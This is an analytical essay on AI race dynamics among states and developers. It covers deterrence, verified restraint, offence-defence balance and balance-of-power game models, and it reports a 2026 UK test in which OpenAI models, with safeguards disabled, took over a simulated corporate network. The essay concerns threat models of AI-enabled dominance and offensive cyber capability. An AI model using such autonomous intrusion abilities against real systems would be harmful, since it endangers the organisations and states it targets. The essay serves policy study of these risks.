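Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C works the same way as openly nationalist calls to beat America's rivals. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good side speed up a dangerous technology so that the bad side doesn't get it first. Alexander's earlier writing calls fair debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it favours whoever is right, whereas violence serves either side equally well. Buterin argues that a lead in AI is like violence in this respect. He also thinks that the AI community in the San Francisco Bay Area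 has moved from building large coalitions to relying on small ones.

Tan's model supports part of this objection. Suppose a state thinks that its own AGI has a 0.6 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.4. With D = 100, leading is worth an extra 20, because the state believes it is reducing the risk of disaster. With I = 1, it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Both states can have it at once, though they can't both be right about whose AGI is safer. The premium is largest for those who fear disaster most.

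Alexander replied that he favours bargaining first and accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange a pause, but does not think a failed bargain obliges the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him comparing SURA to asking Ukraine to stop fighting, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace prefers the case of a Mexican government that discovers drug cartels planning a coup, and a citizens' militia planning to seize power before them and restore democracy afterwards. If the government stopped the cartels, it would be unlikely to reward the militia.

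The analogies differ mainly in whether anybody can stop both sides. In Alexander's examples nobody can, while in Pace's a government can arrest everyone. Plan C is easier to defend if governments are unable or unwilling to act. But a company that races because it expects governments to fail may make it harder for them to act.

Companies may have options other than racing and surrender. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause is unlikely and that much of the hope lies in doing plan C well. But he thinks reasonable calls for companies to stop would probably help plan C too, though he is unsure. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop work on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause. The company would not permanently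 give up its lead, but Irving concedes that such a decision would rest on ambiguous evidence, which companies are not used to acting on.

Plan C also needs a lead long enough to be useful. The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is in effect following a version of the plan and will probably have a lead of less than a month to use. Competitors may not wait during that month. Tan warns that a state that sees its rival close to success may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. States might also sabotage the project, even if its owners sincerely meant to be careful.

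## The view that verified restraint works better than threats

A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its AI projects and to hurry. If it could check that its rivals were holding back, it would have less reason to do either. Some people therefore want states to raise S, the value of leaving things as they are, before they try to worsen the consequences of a bid for dominance. Some of them would halt work on superintelligence, while others would let development continue and ban only attacks.

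Mazarr would rule out only attacks. He rejects MAIM's premise of a sudden leap and expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant discovery would need years of testing and manufacturing before it gave a state much power. If so, no government would face a single moment when it had to strike or submit. He worries more about separate dangers, such as a terrorist's pathogen, which strikes on a rival's data centres would do little to prevent.

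Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and make its society and its computing harder to disable. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In his view, peace lasted because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, but MAIM would make striking first a policy.

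The plan depends heavily on Mazarr's forecast. If a leap is possible after all, a first mover would want exactly this kind of hardened project that rivals have promised not to attack. Mazarr concedes that leaders who came to believe in a leap might be tempted to attack, but he sees little sign that American or Chinese officials think this way now.

### Why a race may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that the first superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. These assumptions are the usual reasons for racing, but they also make a race extremely dangerous. Rivals that understood the stakes might attack before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of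 it. And the few people in charge of the AI could overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, two states that hold back get 10 each and two that race get 1 each, while a lone racer gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is the better reply to a racer, but restraint is the better reply to restraint. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, a state should hold back when

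10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Inspections could therefore miss a great deal and still be good enough. The result depends on how little a lone racer gains, though. If it got 9, the required confidence would be 50 percent, and if it got more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

A cautious government might still build superintelligence if it fears that a rival will. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build the system if it does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building the system to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

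Arms inspections often fail because they reveal other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than AI in general, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that states could keep apart from military computers. Training methods that need less computing power could remove this advantage.

### When a leader and a laggard would pause

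Whether states face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm of size c. Suppose that being first to AGI is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Accelerating then gains that country 0.2 × 80 = 16, before subtracting c. If c is below 16, both accelerate, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 16, they are in a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers the harm whatever it does.

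Repetition can sustain restraint even when c is too low to do so on its own. Suppose c is 10 and, in each round before AGI arrives, the countries earn 5 each if both hold back and 3 each if both accelerate, while a lone accelerator earns 6. Each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. This threat is enough to make both hold back if AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in any round, but not if the chance is 90 percent, because AGI will then probably arrive before either country can punish the other.

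Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state start ahead. Each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. Four quantities decide what they do:

- the leader's capability gap, Δ;
- the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if both benefit equally;
- the cost of losing control, C, measured against a safe win worth 1;
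- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the better-placed state less sure of winning.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give the following values of C above which each state prefers to pause:

| Gap (Δ) | Leader, if the laggard pauses | Laggard, if the leader pauses | Leader, even if the laggard races | Laggard, even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
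| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

The laggard is usually harder to persuade than the leader. At a gap of 0.2 and a cost between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it, which a coalition watching only the leader would miss.

An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, whereas Roussel and colleagues expect racing to be most tempting near parity. The table partly supports both. Two equal states can sustain a pause at a cost of 1.6, but with a gap of 0.1 the cost must reach 2.8. However, equal states also need to trust each other over a wider range of costs, because at any cost up to 8.9 each would race if it expected the other to.

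A smaller prize for winning helps, and so does more uncertainty about the result of a sprint, which makes sprinting less attractive. At parity, cutting the prize W to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty σ lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but in their equations one state still wins safely when both pause. A leader with a gap of 0.2 would win 88 percent of the time, which is a large part of why it is so willing to pause. A lasting ban would remove that chance of winning, so the table probably overstates how readily a leader would accept one. Roussel and colleagues also cite opinion polls and government summits as evidence that fear of losing control is growing. These show concern, but not that a government would give up a lead because of it, and they accept that competition still dominates.

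The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If restraint is rational only when it is mutual, each government needs a way to check that the other is holding back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust.

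### How a leader could reassure its rivals

If one state gets far ahead anyway, it could try to convince the others that it won't use its lead to crush them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and identifies two obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, and a government with good intentions today may change its intentions or be replaced.

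Spending money to show goodwill doesn't help, because an aggressive leader would gladly pay the same amount to avoid an attack until it was ready. The cost has to fall on the leader only if it breaks its word, and has to be at least as large as what it would gain. Patell and Guest discuss these measures, among others:

| Measure | What it signals | Why a rival might disbelieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly promising to respect other states' sovereignty | The leader would damage its reputation by breaking its word | A dominant state may not need a good reputation, and its voters may not object |
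| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | The people in charge don't want to dominate | Officials leave, and power may change those who stay |
| Giving Congress more say over first strikes | A president would find it harder to attack alone | A brief or covert attack using AI might escape the legal definitions |
| Training AI systems to refuse to help violate sovereignty | The leader's own AI would obstruct an attack | The training is unreliable, and the leader may have a secret model without it |
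| Keeping AI chips in a foreign country that could seize them | An attack would cost the leader computing power | Dominance may be worth more than the chips, or the leader may take them back by force |
| Building weapons that fire only in response to aggression | The leader could not use them to strike first | It may own other weapons, or deceive the sensors |
| Making key assets shut down after a first strike | The leader would trigger its own penalty | It may build replacements that lack the mechanism |

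The last three are speculative, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. But a rival doesn't have to be certain of its safety to hold off from attacking. Suppose B would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from domination by A, so that it attacks only if it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. If B sees a 50 percent chance that A will gain a decisive advantage and a 60 percent chance that A would then abuse it, the risk of domination is 30 percent and B attacks. Measures that reduced the 60 percent to 35 would lower the risk to 17.5 percent, and B would wait. Weak signals can therefore prevent a war if B is already unsure, but they would do little to reassure a rival convinced that A will both win and abuse its victory.

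### What a third party changes

Most of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, and Katzke and Futerman's payoffs roughly show how much less. Suppose a single racer spoils restraint for everyone. A state still needs to be at least 11 percent confident that all the others will hold back. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 33 percent likely to hold back when there are two of them, and 58 percent when there are four. If the payoff for racing alone is 9 instead of 2, these figures rise to 71 and 84 percent.

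A third state can also make an agreement stronger. It could, for example, hold the chips that a leader offers as a deposit. In a pact between two states, the obvious punishment is to start racing again, which ends restraint for both. With three states, two could cut off the third's supplies while continuing to hold back themselves, although each would prefer that the other bear the burden. If only the United States and China promised not to attack each other's projects, Russia or France might see two dominant powers forming instead of one.

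### American and Chinese contacts in 2026

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives November as the date of the next round. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, but describes no major breakthroughs.

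*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives an example of what such a channel might be for. It recounts a CNN report that a chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the finding. Neither government has linked this incident to the new channel. According to the commentary, the channel was still a concept in late September, and the two sides had not agreed on who would decide what counts as a serious threat.

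Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump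 opposed worldwide rules.

These contacts may make an accidental war less likely, and B could use an incident channel to ask A about a suspicious project before attacking it. But they do not limit how fast either country develops AI or let one inspect the other. The understanding on military decisions would not stop a bid for dominance either, since a human could order it.

### Who would punish a breach

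The main objection to relying on agreements is that somebody still has to punish a state that breaks one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, sees a need for pressure even before a deal is reached. He expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Abraham and colleagues point out that punishment works only if states can detect a breach, so inspections would support threats of punishment but could not replace them.

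Katzke and Futerman reply that a state in a trust dilemma has no reason to cheat as long as it believes the others are holding back. They think the prospect of war over a rogue project may be enough to enforce restraint. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes some precedent for restraint without enforcement, an earlier understanding between the two countries about the role of AI. Each had already decided for its own reasons that restraint was a good idea, so they negotiated only when and how to announce the understanding.

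That precedent is encouraging for limits that require little sacrifice from a state, but giving up a possible decisive advantage could be a large sacrifice. Katzke and Futerman's proposal also still relies on the prospect of war, which is much the same threat that MAIM relies on, though they make it less prominent. And their approach requires every government to see the situation as a trust dilemma. A government that cares less about losing control, or that comes to power after the others have signed, may decide that a decisive advantage is worth cheating for.

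Even the agreement in the earlier example, which raised the status quo's value to 50, would not stop A from trying to seize a decisive lead once its chance of success passed 0.67. The other states would then have to lower A's chances or increase its losses. The agreement would help them mainly by giving them inspectors and a clear breach to respond to.

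## The view that no lead will be decisive

Most of the arguments so far assume that a developer far enough ahead could dominate the rest. Sceptics accept that AI may become very powerful but doubt that being first brings lasting control. The leading developer would have to turn its better models into weapons or wealth and overcome every serious rival before those rivals copied the models or found a defence. The rivals may not even need a coalition if each can afford to defend itself.

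### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Political scientists use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Robert Jervis made it central to his 1978 account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

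The balance between attack and defence affects how big a lead A needs. Suppose a dollar of defence cancels three dollars of attack. A then needs more than three times B's budget to overpower B, and more than twelve times B's budget to overpower B, C, D and E at once if those four spend the same. If a dollar of attack cancels three dollars of defence, A needs only a little more than a third of B's budget. Any of the five could then defeat any other, and striking first would matter more than being ahead.

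Jervis's other variable is whether states can tell attack from defence. A fortress can't be used to invade, so building one seldom alarms a state's neighbours. Many weapons are more ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning by acquiring offensive weapons.

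Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

| Advantage | Can states tell attack from defence? | What Jervis expects | His example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Even peaceful states behave like aggressors | Europe before the First World War, roughly |
| Defence | No | States still alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe | Most of history |
| Attack | Yes | Peaceful states get warning, but aggression may succeed | Missile submarines that an enemy can find |
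| Defence | Yes | Aggression is difficult and easy to recognise | Missile submarines that nobody can find |

Europe is only a rough example because its governments were wrong about the balance between offence and defence. They expected short, decisive wars, so each wanted to strike first once war seemed likely. Trenches and machine guns then gave defence an overwhelming advantage. A could make the same mistake and start a fight over a lead that would never have been decisive.

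### Where AI might fall

AI affects many weapons, but not necessarily in the same way. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are hard to tell apart, because a model that can find a flaw in a rival's software can also find one in its owner's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration errors, and found and fixed several.

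For now, AI probably helps cyber attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An attacker's AI system gets a clear signal when a break-in works, so it can keep trying on its own. A defender's system often gets no such signal, and a bad repair can shut down the business, so a person has to weigh each step.

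That puts cyberattacks closest to Jervis's most dangerous world, though perhaps not permanently. The head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (quoted in Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If defenders can clear the backlog of old flaws faster than new ones appear, the advantage could shift to them.

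Missile submarines help create the safest conditions as long as they stay hidden. If AI made them easy to find, attackers would gain the advantage, although other states might notice the search equipment.

A modest shift towards defence may not be an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states do best when defence has a large advantage, but as attack gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises again.

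### How power could stay dispersed

Jervis argues that states of similar size can't conquer one another if defence takes few resources, and that the lack of a government above them then matters much less. Under those conditions, B could hold out against A even if C, D and E did nothing. People often argue that peace inside a country depends on a government stronger than any citizen, and that without a world government the first to attack will win. This is convincing only if attack has the advantage.

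A bid for dominance is also hard to hide from rivals who are looking for it, because they may need to notice only one of its steps. If a bid takes 50 steps and each carries an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, A has about an 8 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. Larger operations involve more steps and more people who might talk. Rivals can make A less certain of its chances by keeping their detection methods secret.

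Power will stay dispersed only if defence remains affordable as attackers' models improve. Several developers therefore need models that can find weaknesses in the developers' own defences before A does, along with backups and essential services that can survive a first attack. A must also face consequences if it is detected, or it could carry on openly.

The main objection is that A's lead might change the balance. A superintelligence could invent weapons for which no defence exists, or secretly build up forces underground or in space. Today's costs of attack and defence would then be a poor guide. Jervis describes many such changes, including the spread of firearms in the late fifteenth century, which made old fortresses obsolete. The sceptics are right only if rivals can adapt before A can exploit such a change.

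### What a leader would have to overcome

Claims that AI will overturn deterrence also tend to treat AI as a single weapon. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds a good deal of hype in such claims, including the argument for MAIM. She compares AI to electricity, which makes many other things work better, and expects AI's effects on deterrence to vary by use. Automated retaliation, for example, could make a threat more believable, but it could also leave a rival unsure that the threatener could call off the punishment if the rival complied.

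Lonergan does not conclude that deterrence is safe. She mostly discusses existing technology, so her essay is weaker evidence about superintelligence. Her doubts also apply to the proposed remedy, because a coalition can't easily forbid a capability that nobody can describe yet, especially without reliable signs that a rival is close to it.

Nuclear retaliation is the most obvious obstacle for A. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and A has a 95 percent chance of destroying each before it can fire. If the chances are independent, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one survives. At 99 percent, the chance is about 10 percent. They may not be independent, though, since a method that finds one submarine may find them all. AI could also help the side that is hiding. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception and act as a "fog of war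 machine".

Even a secure nuclear arsenal has limited uses. It may deter an invasion, but a government is unlikely to start a nuclear war to stop A's companies from taking over its markets. Most states don't have nuclear weapons, and neither does a company such as B if the five developers are firms.

A would also have to put its inventions to use, which Mazarr expects to take years. Lonergan adds that armed forces may not adopt a new capability effectively. She cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armed forces with planning and logistics but not to replace human judgement in battle. A very capable AI might shorten these delays by designing factories or running operations itself, but it would still need materials, energy and access to equipment.

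Meanwhile, rivals can copy or steal what A has done. The NCSC attributes part of the recent increase in AI-driven attacks to cheap, capable open models, which anyone can download (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no new abilities from the AI. Here AI has spread an existing capability more widely, which makes dominance by one actor less likely but does not make the world safer.

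These obstacles are less likely to stop A if the means of overcoming one also helps to overcome the others. If A had an independent 50% chance of overcoming each of the three, its chance of overcoming them all would be about one in eight. If a single superintelligence could find the submarines, speed up production and protect its own secrets, the chance would be closer to one in two.

### The cyber test of December 2026

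Cyberattacks require little manufacturing, so they may be the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into power over others. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

The network, called Zero Energy, imitates that of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with a security firm, without deliberately adding a way in. The models began without login details and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models were given only this objective. They formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

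*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions matter a great deal for what the test implies about a defended state:

| Condition | What it means for a defended state |
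|---|---|
| Automated protection, but no human or AI defenders responding | Active defenders would have had hours in which to notice the intrusion and respond |
| The models' safeguards were off | The results don't reflect public use, but a developer attacking with its own model could also turn them off |
| A router fault let the models pose as machines inside the network | They started as if they had already gained a foothold, which a state might get through a spy |
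| A small network with no cloud services or real users | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| Older software updates, and one Windows protection off | A fully updated network might be harder to enter |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test measured. But disarming a state would be much harder than gaining control of one company's computers. A would have to enter many different systems, some probably better protected, and keep control while people tried to throw it out. The test included no nuclear command system and did not measure whether the models could stay hidden or cause lasting damage.

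There is also some evidence that the hardest targets can still withstand attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

The test still weakens the sceptics' case, because the models got past a careful design with automated protection, and the attacks were cheap. At $168 each, ten thousand attacks like these would cost about $1.7 million, so having many targets is less of an obstacle than it used to be.

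Progress was also very fast. AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in November. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Even so, a few months' lead could sometimes decide whether an attack works.

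If A's rival B also has a model this good, B could use it to break into A's data centre and disable the project. The test is therefore evidence both that a lead could be dangerous and that others could stop A from getting one. Which effect is larger depends on how far behind B is and how well each side defends itself.

### How a smaller prize changes the choice

In A's condition for defecting, the sceptics' argument is about the prize, V. With the earlier losses and status quo unchanged, the largest prize at which A still holds back depends on how many rivals act:

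| Rivals that act | A's chance of success (q) | Largest prize at which A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 183 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 650 |

When acting subtracted 5 from each rival's payoff, none of them acted, and A dashed for a prize of 100. If the prize were only 25, the dash would be worth 0.9 × 25 − 5 = 17.5, less than the 20 that A already has, so A would hold back even though it expected no resistance. But this depends on A running some risk of failure. If its chance of success were above about 0.93, it would dash even for a prize of 25, unless an agreement raised the value of the status quo to at least 25.

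A may hold back even if it thinks dominance is possible. Suppose a successful dash brings dominance worth 100 with some probability, and otherwise a temporary lead worth 10. If no rivals act, A holds back when it thinks the chance of dominance is below about 20 percent. But if A values dominance at 1,000, that threshold falls below 2 percent. The sceptics would then have to convince A's leaders, whose beliefs determine whether it dashes, that dominance is very unlikely.

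Reducing the prize only partway could make a dash more likely, because rivals with less at stake have less reason to resist, as in the oil-field example. Suppose each rival stands to lose a fifth of whatever A would win, and acting costs it 3. At a prize of 100, all four act and A holds back. At 40, each rival stands to lose 8, so acting is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to it, less than the cost of 3. None of them acts, and A dashes. With these numbers, A dashes for any prize between about 28 and 75, which is large enough to tempt A but too small for its rivals to act.

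## Which distributions of capability are stable

Real developers differ in strength, unlike the five in the earlier examples, and small differences can change who is able to stop whom. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose developed a theory of this for states in a 1989 book, and its basic version requires only addition. Wagner had already analysed a closely related model in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986).

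### Dividing a fixed total

Each actor holds part of a fixed stock of resources, here 300 units. The actors want these resources and also fight with them. Any coalition with more than 150 units, half of the total, can take everything from the rest. Nobody enforces agreements, so the members of a winning coalition may turn on one another as soon as they would gain from it.

An actor is essential if its weight turns at least one losing coalition into a winning one. No coalition needs a nonessential actor to win, so nobody has a reason to protect it.

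| Resources | Who can win | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | Any two actors | All three are essential and survive |
| 130, 90, 70, 10 | Any two of the three largest | The fourth never tips a coalition and has no protection |
| 150, 100, 50 | Nobody can beat the leader, and the leader can't beat the other two together | The system freezes |
| 160, 80, 60 | The leader alone | The leader can take everything |

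In the first case, suppose that A and B, with 120 and 100 units, plan to divide C's 80. Once C is gone, whichever of them has more than 150 can take everything the other has. The only split that is safe for both gives A 30 units and B 50, leaving each with 150. C can prevent the attack by giving A 30 units first. A then has 150, the most it could safely have reached by fighting, and C survives with 50.

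That transfer produces the third case, in which nobody can gain by attacking. B and C together have exactly as much as A, so neither side can win. If A joined B in attacking C and gained even one unit, it would have more than 150 and could then take everything from B. B would therefore insist on taking all of C's resources, which leaves A with no reason to attack. The same reasoning stops A and C from attacking B.

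Ordeshook and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resources are stable if shares change only because some economies grow faster than others. The third case has both kinds, but the first has only system stability, since C survives but may have to give up resources to do so. A weak AI developer might similarly stay independent only by giving up chips or customers.

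Oddly, the system is most settled when one actor owns half of everything, but in practice this peace would be fragile. If A had 149 of the 300 units, B and C could take them all, and if it had 151, it could conquer both. Nobody can measure AI capability to one part in 300, so a developer with close to half would probably frighten its rivals.

The fourth actor in the second case is in danger because of how the other shares happen to be distributed. Its 10 units bring A only to 140, and B and C can beat A without it. If the shares were 130, 80, 65 and 25, A and the fourth actor would together have 155, while B and C would have only 145 and would need its help to beat A. The fourth actor could then turn as many losing coalitions into winning ones as B could, although B has more than three times its resources.

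With three actors this problem can't arise. If none of them has half, any two have more than half, so even a very weak third actor is essential. Wagner finds that systems of two to five actors can be stable, and that three is the most stable number in a precisely defined sense. He also finds that conflict of interest promotes stability. An actor that loses whatever another gains has good reason not to help the other get past half.

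These results are about an idealised world. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) shows that a balance of power can protect every state without anyone to enforce agreements. Niou and Ordeshook claim this only for "at least one world", which they compare to the frictionless planes of physics textbooks.

### Wasted effort and faster growth

Friction matters most when the coalition fights. Its members may duplicate work, withhold secrets or leave the effort to one another, so that their resources count for only a fraction, e, of what they would be worth under one command. If the leader's share is s, the others together have 1 − s, and they can stop the leader only if

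e(1 − s) > s, or s < e/(1 + e).

| Coalition's efficiency (e) | The coalition can stop a leader whose share is below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 17% |

At an efficiency of 0.6, the division into 120, 100 and 80 is no longer safe. B and C have 180 units between them, but these are only as effective as 108, which is less than A's 120. A division among five equal developers is safe at much lower efficiency. The other four can stop A even if they waste almost three-quarters of their effort. If only two of them take part, they can waste no more than half.

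Efficiency can also be above 1, if disabling a project takes fewer resources than protecting it. Supporters of MAIM in effect believe it is well above 1. At an efficiency of 3, a single rival with 10 percent of all capability could stop any developer with less than 30 percent, and the exact distribution would hardly matter. The disagreement over MAIM is therefore partly about whether efficiency is closer to 3 or to 0.6, and nobody has measured it.

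Growth can overturn a stable distribution without anyone attacking. Only relative growth matters, since shares stay the same if everyone doubles. A leader with 35 percent faces rivals who together hold 65 percent, so its growth factor must be 1.86 times theirs for it to reach half. If the coalition's efficiency is 0.6, the leader needs only 37.5 percent to be out of the coalition's reach.

| Leader's growth relative to the rest | Time from 35% to 50% | Time from 35% to 37.5% |
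|---|---|---|
| 20% faster each year | 3.4 years | 7 months |
| Doubles each year | 11 months | 2 months |
| Doubles every three months | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |

A coalition that overestimates its efficiency will overestimate how long it can wait. If the leader doubled each year relative to the rest, the coalition might think it had most of a year when it had two months. Developers that start out equal have longer to act. At the same rate, a leader starting with 20 percent would take about 15 months to reach 37.5 percent and two years to reach half.

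Rivals that foresee this have a reason to launch a preventive strike, attacking while they can still win to stop the leader from growing stronger. The strike may therefore come when the leader is still far from dominance and has done nothing hostile. Ordeshook and colleagues extend their theory to include growth, preventive war, the costs of war, and geography.

### Why equal power need not mean peace

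All the actors in a system can survive and still fight one another often. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin (2024) argues that systems of three great powers are more warlike than systems with two or many. He finds that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, as the theory would suggest, and that if one power suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it. He relies on three historical cases, which is thin support for so general a claim. His claim doesn't contradict Wagner's result, which concerns only whether states survive.

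Whether two states fight may depend less on how power is divided than on whether the benefits are divided in the same way. In a model from Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory. Either can accept an offer, make a counteroffer or go to war, and the winner of a war gets everything. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10:

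| A's chance of winning a war | A's present share | What A can expect from war | What B can expect from war | Who would gain by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 40 | Nobody |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 40 | B, which now has 20 |
| 80% | 80 | 70 | 10 | Nobody |
| 80% | 50 | 70 | 10 | A, which now has 50 |

Equal power is peaceful in the first row but dangerous in the second. In the model, the probability of war is zero when neither side would gain by fighting, and it generally rises as the gap grows between each side's share of the power and its share of the benefits. A side that would gain by fighting doesn't always have to, because the other may offer it more. Negotiations fail only because each side is unsure how willing the other is to fight.

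Powell points out that a weaker state is more likely to accept any particular demand, but a stronger opponent will also demand more. Theorists who expect unequal power to produce peace stress the first effect, and those who expect equal power to produce it stress the second.

The statistical studies Powell reviews don't settle whether an equal distribution of power is more peaceful. Siverson and Tennefoss found that it was, while Kim and Moul found the opposite. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found equality more peaceful in the nineteenth century and less so in the twentieth. Others found no significant relationship, and Mansfield found that war was least likely at both extremes. If the gap between power and benefits is what matters, studies that measure only power could easily produce these mixed results.

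For AI developers, this suggests that a sudden jump in capability is dangerous even if it leaves the leader with well under half of the total. Markets, chip supplies and political influence would still reflect the old distribution, and the leader could demand a larger share of them. The same reasoning complicates proposals to share the benefits of AI. The strongest developer would be dissatisfied with an equal split, and the others might see a split in proportion to strength as surrender.

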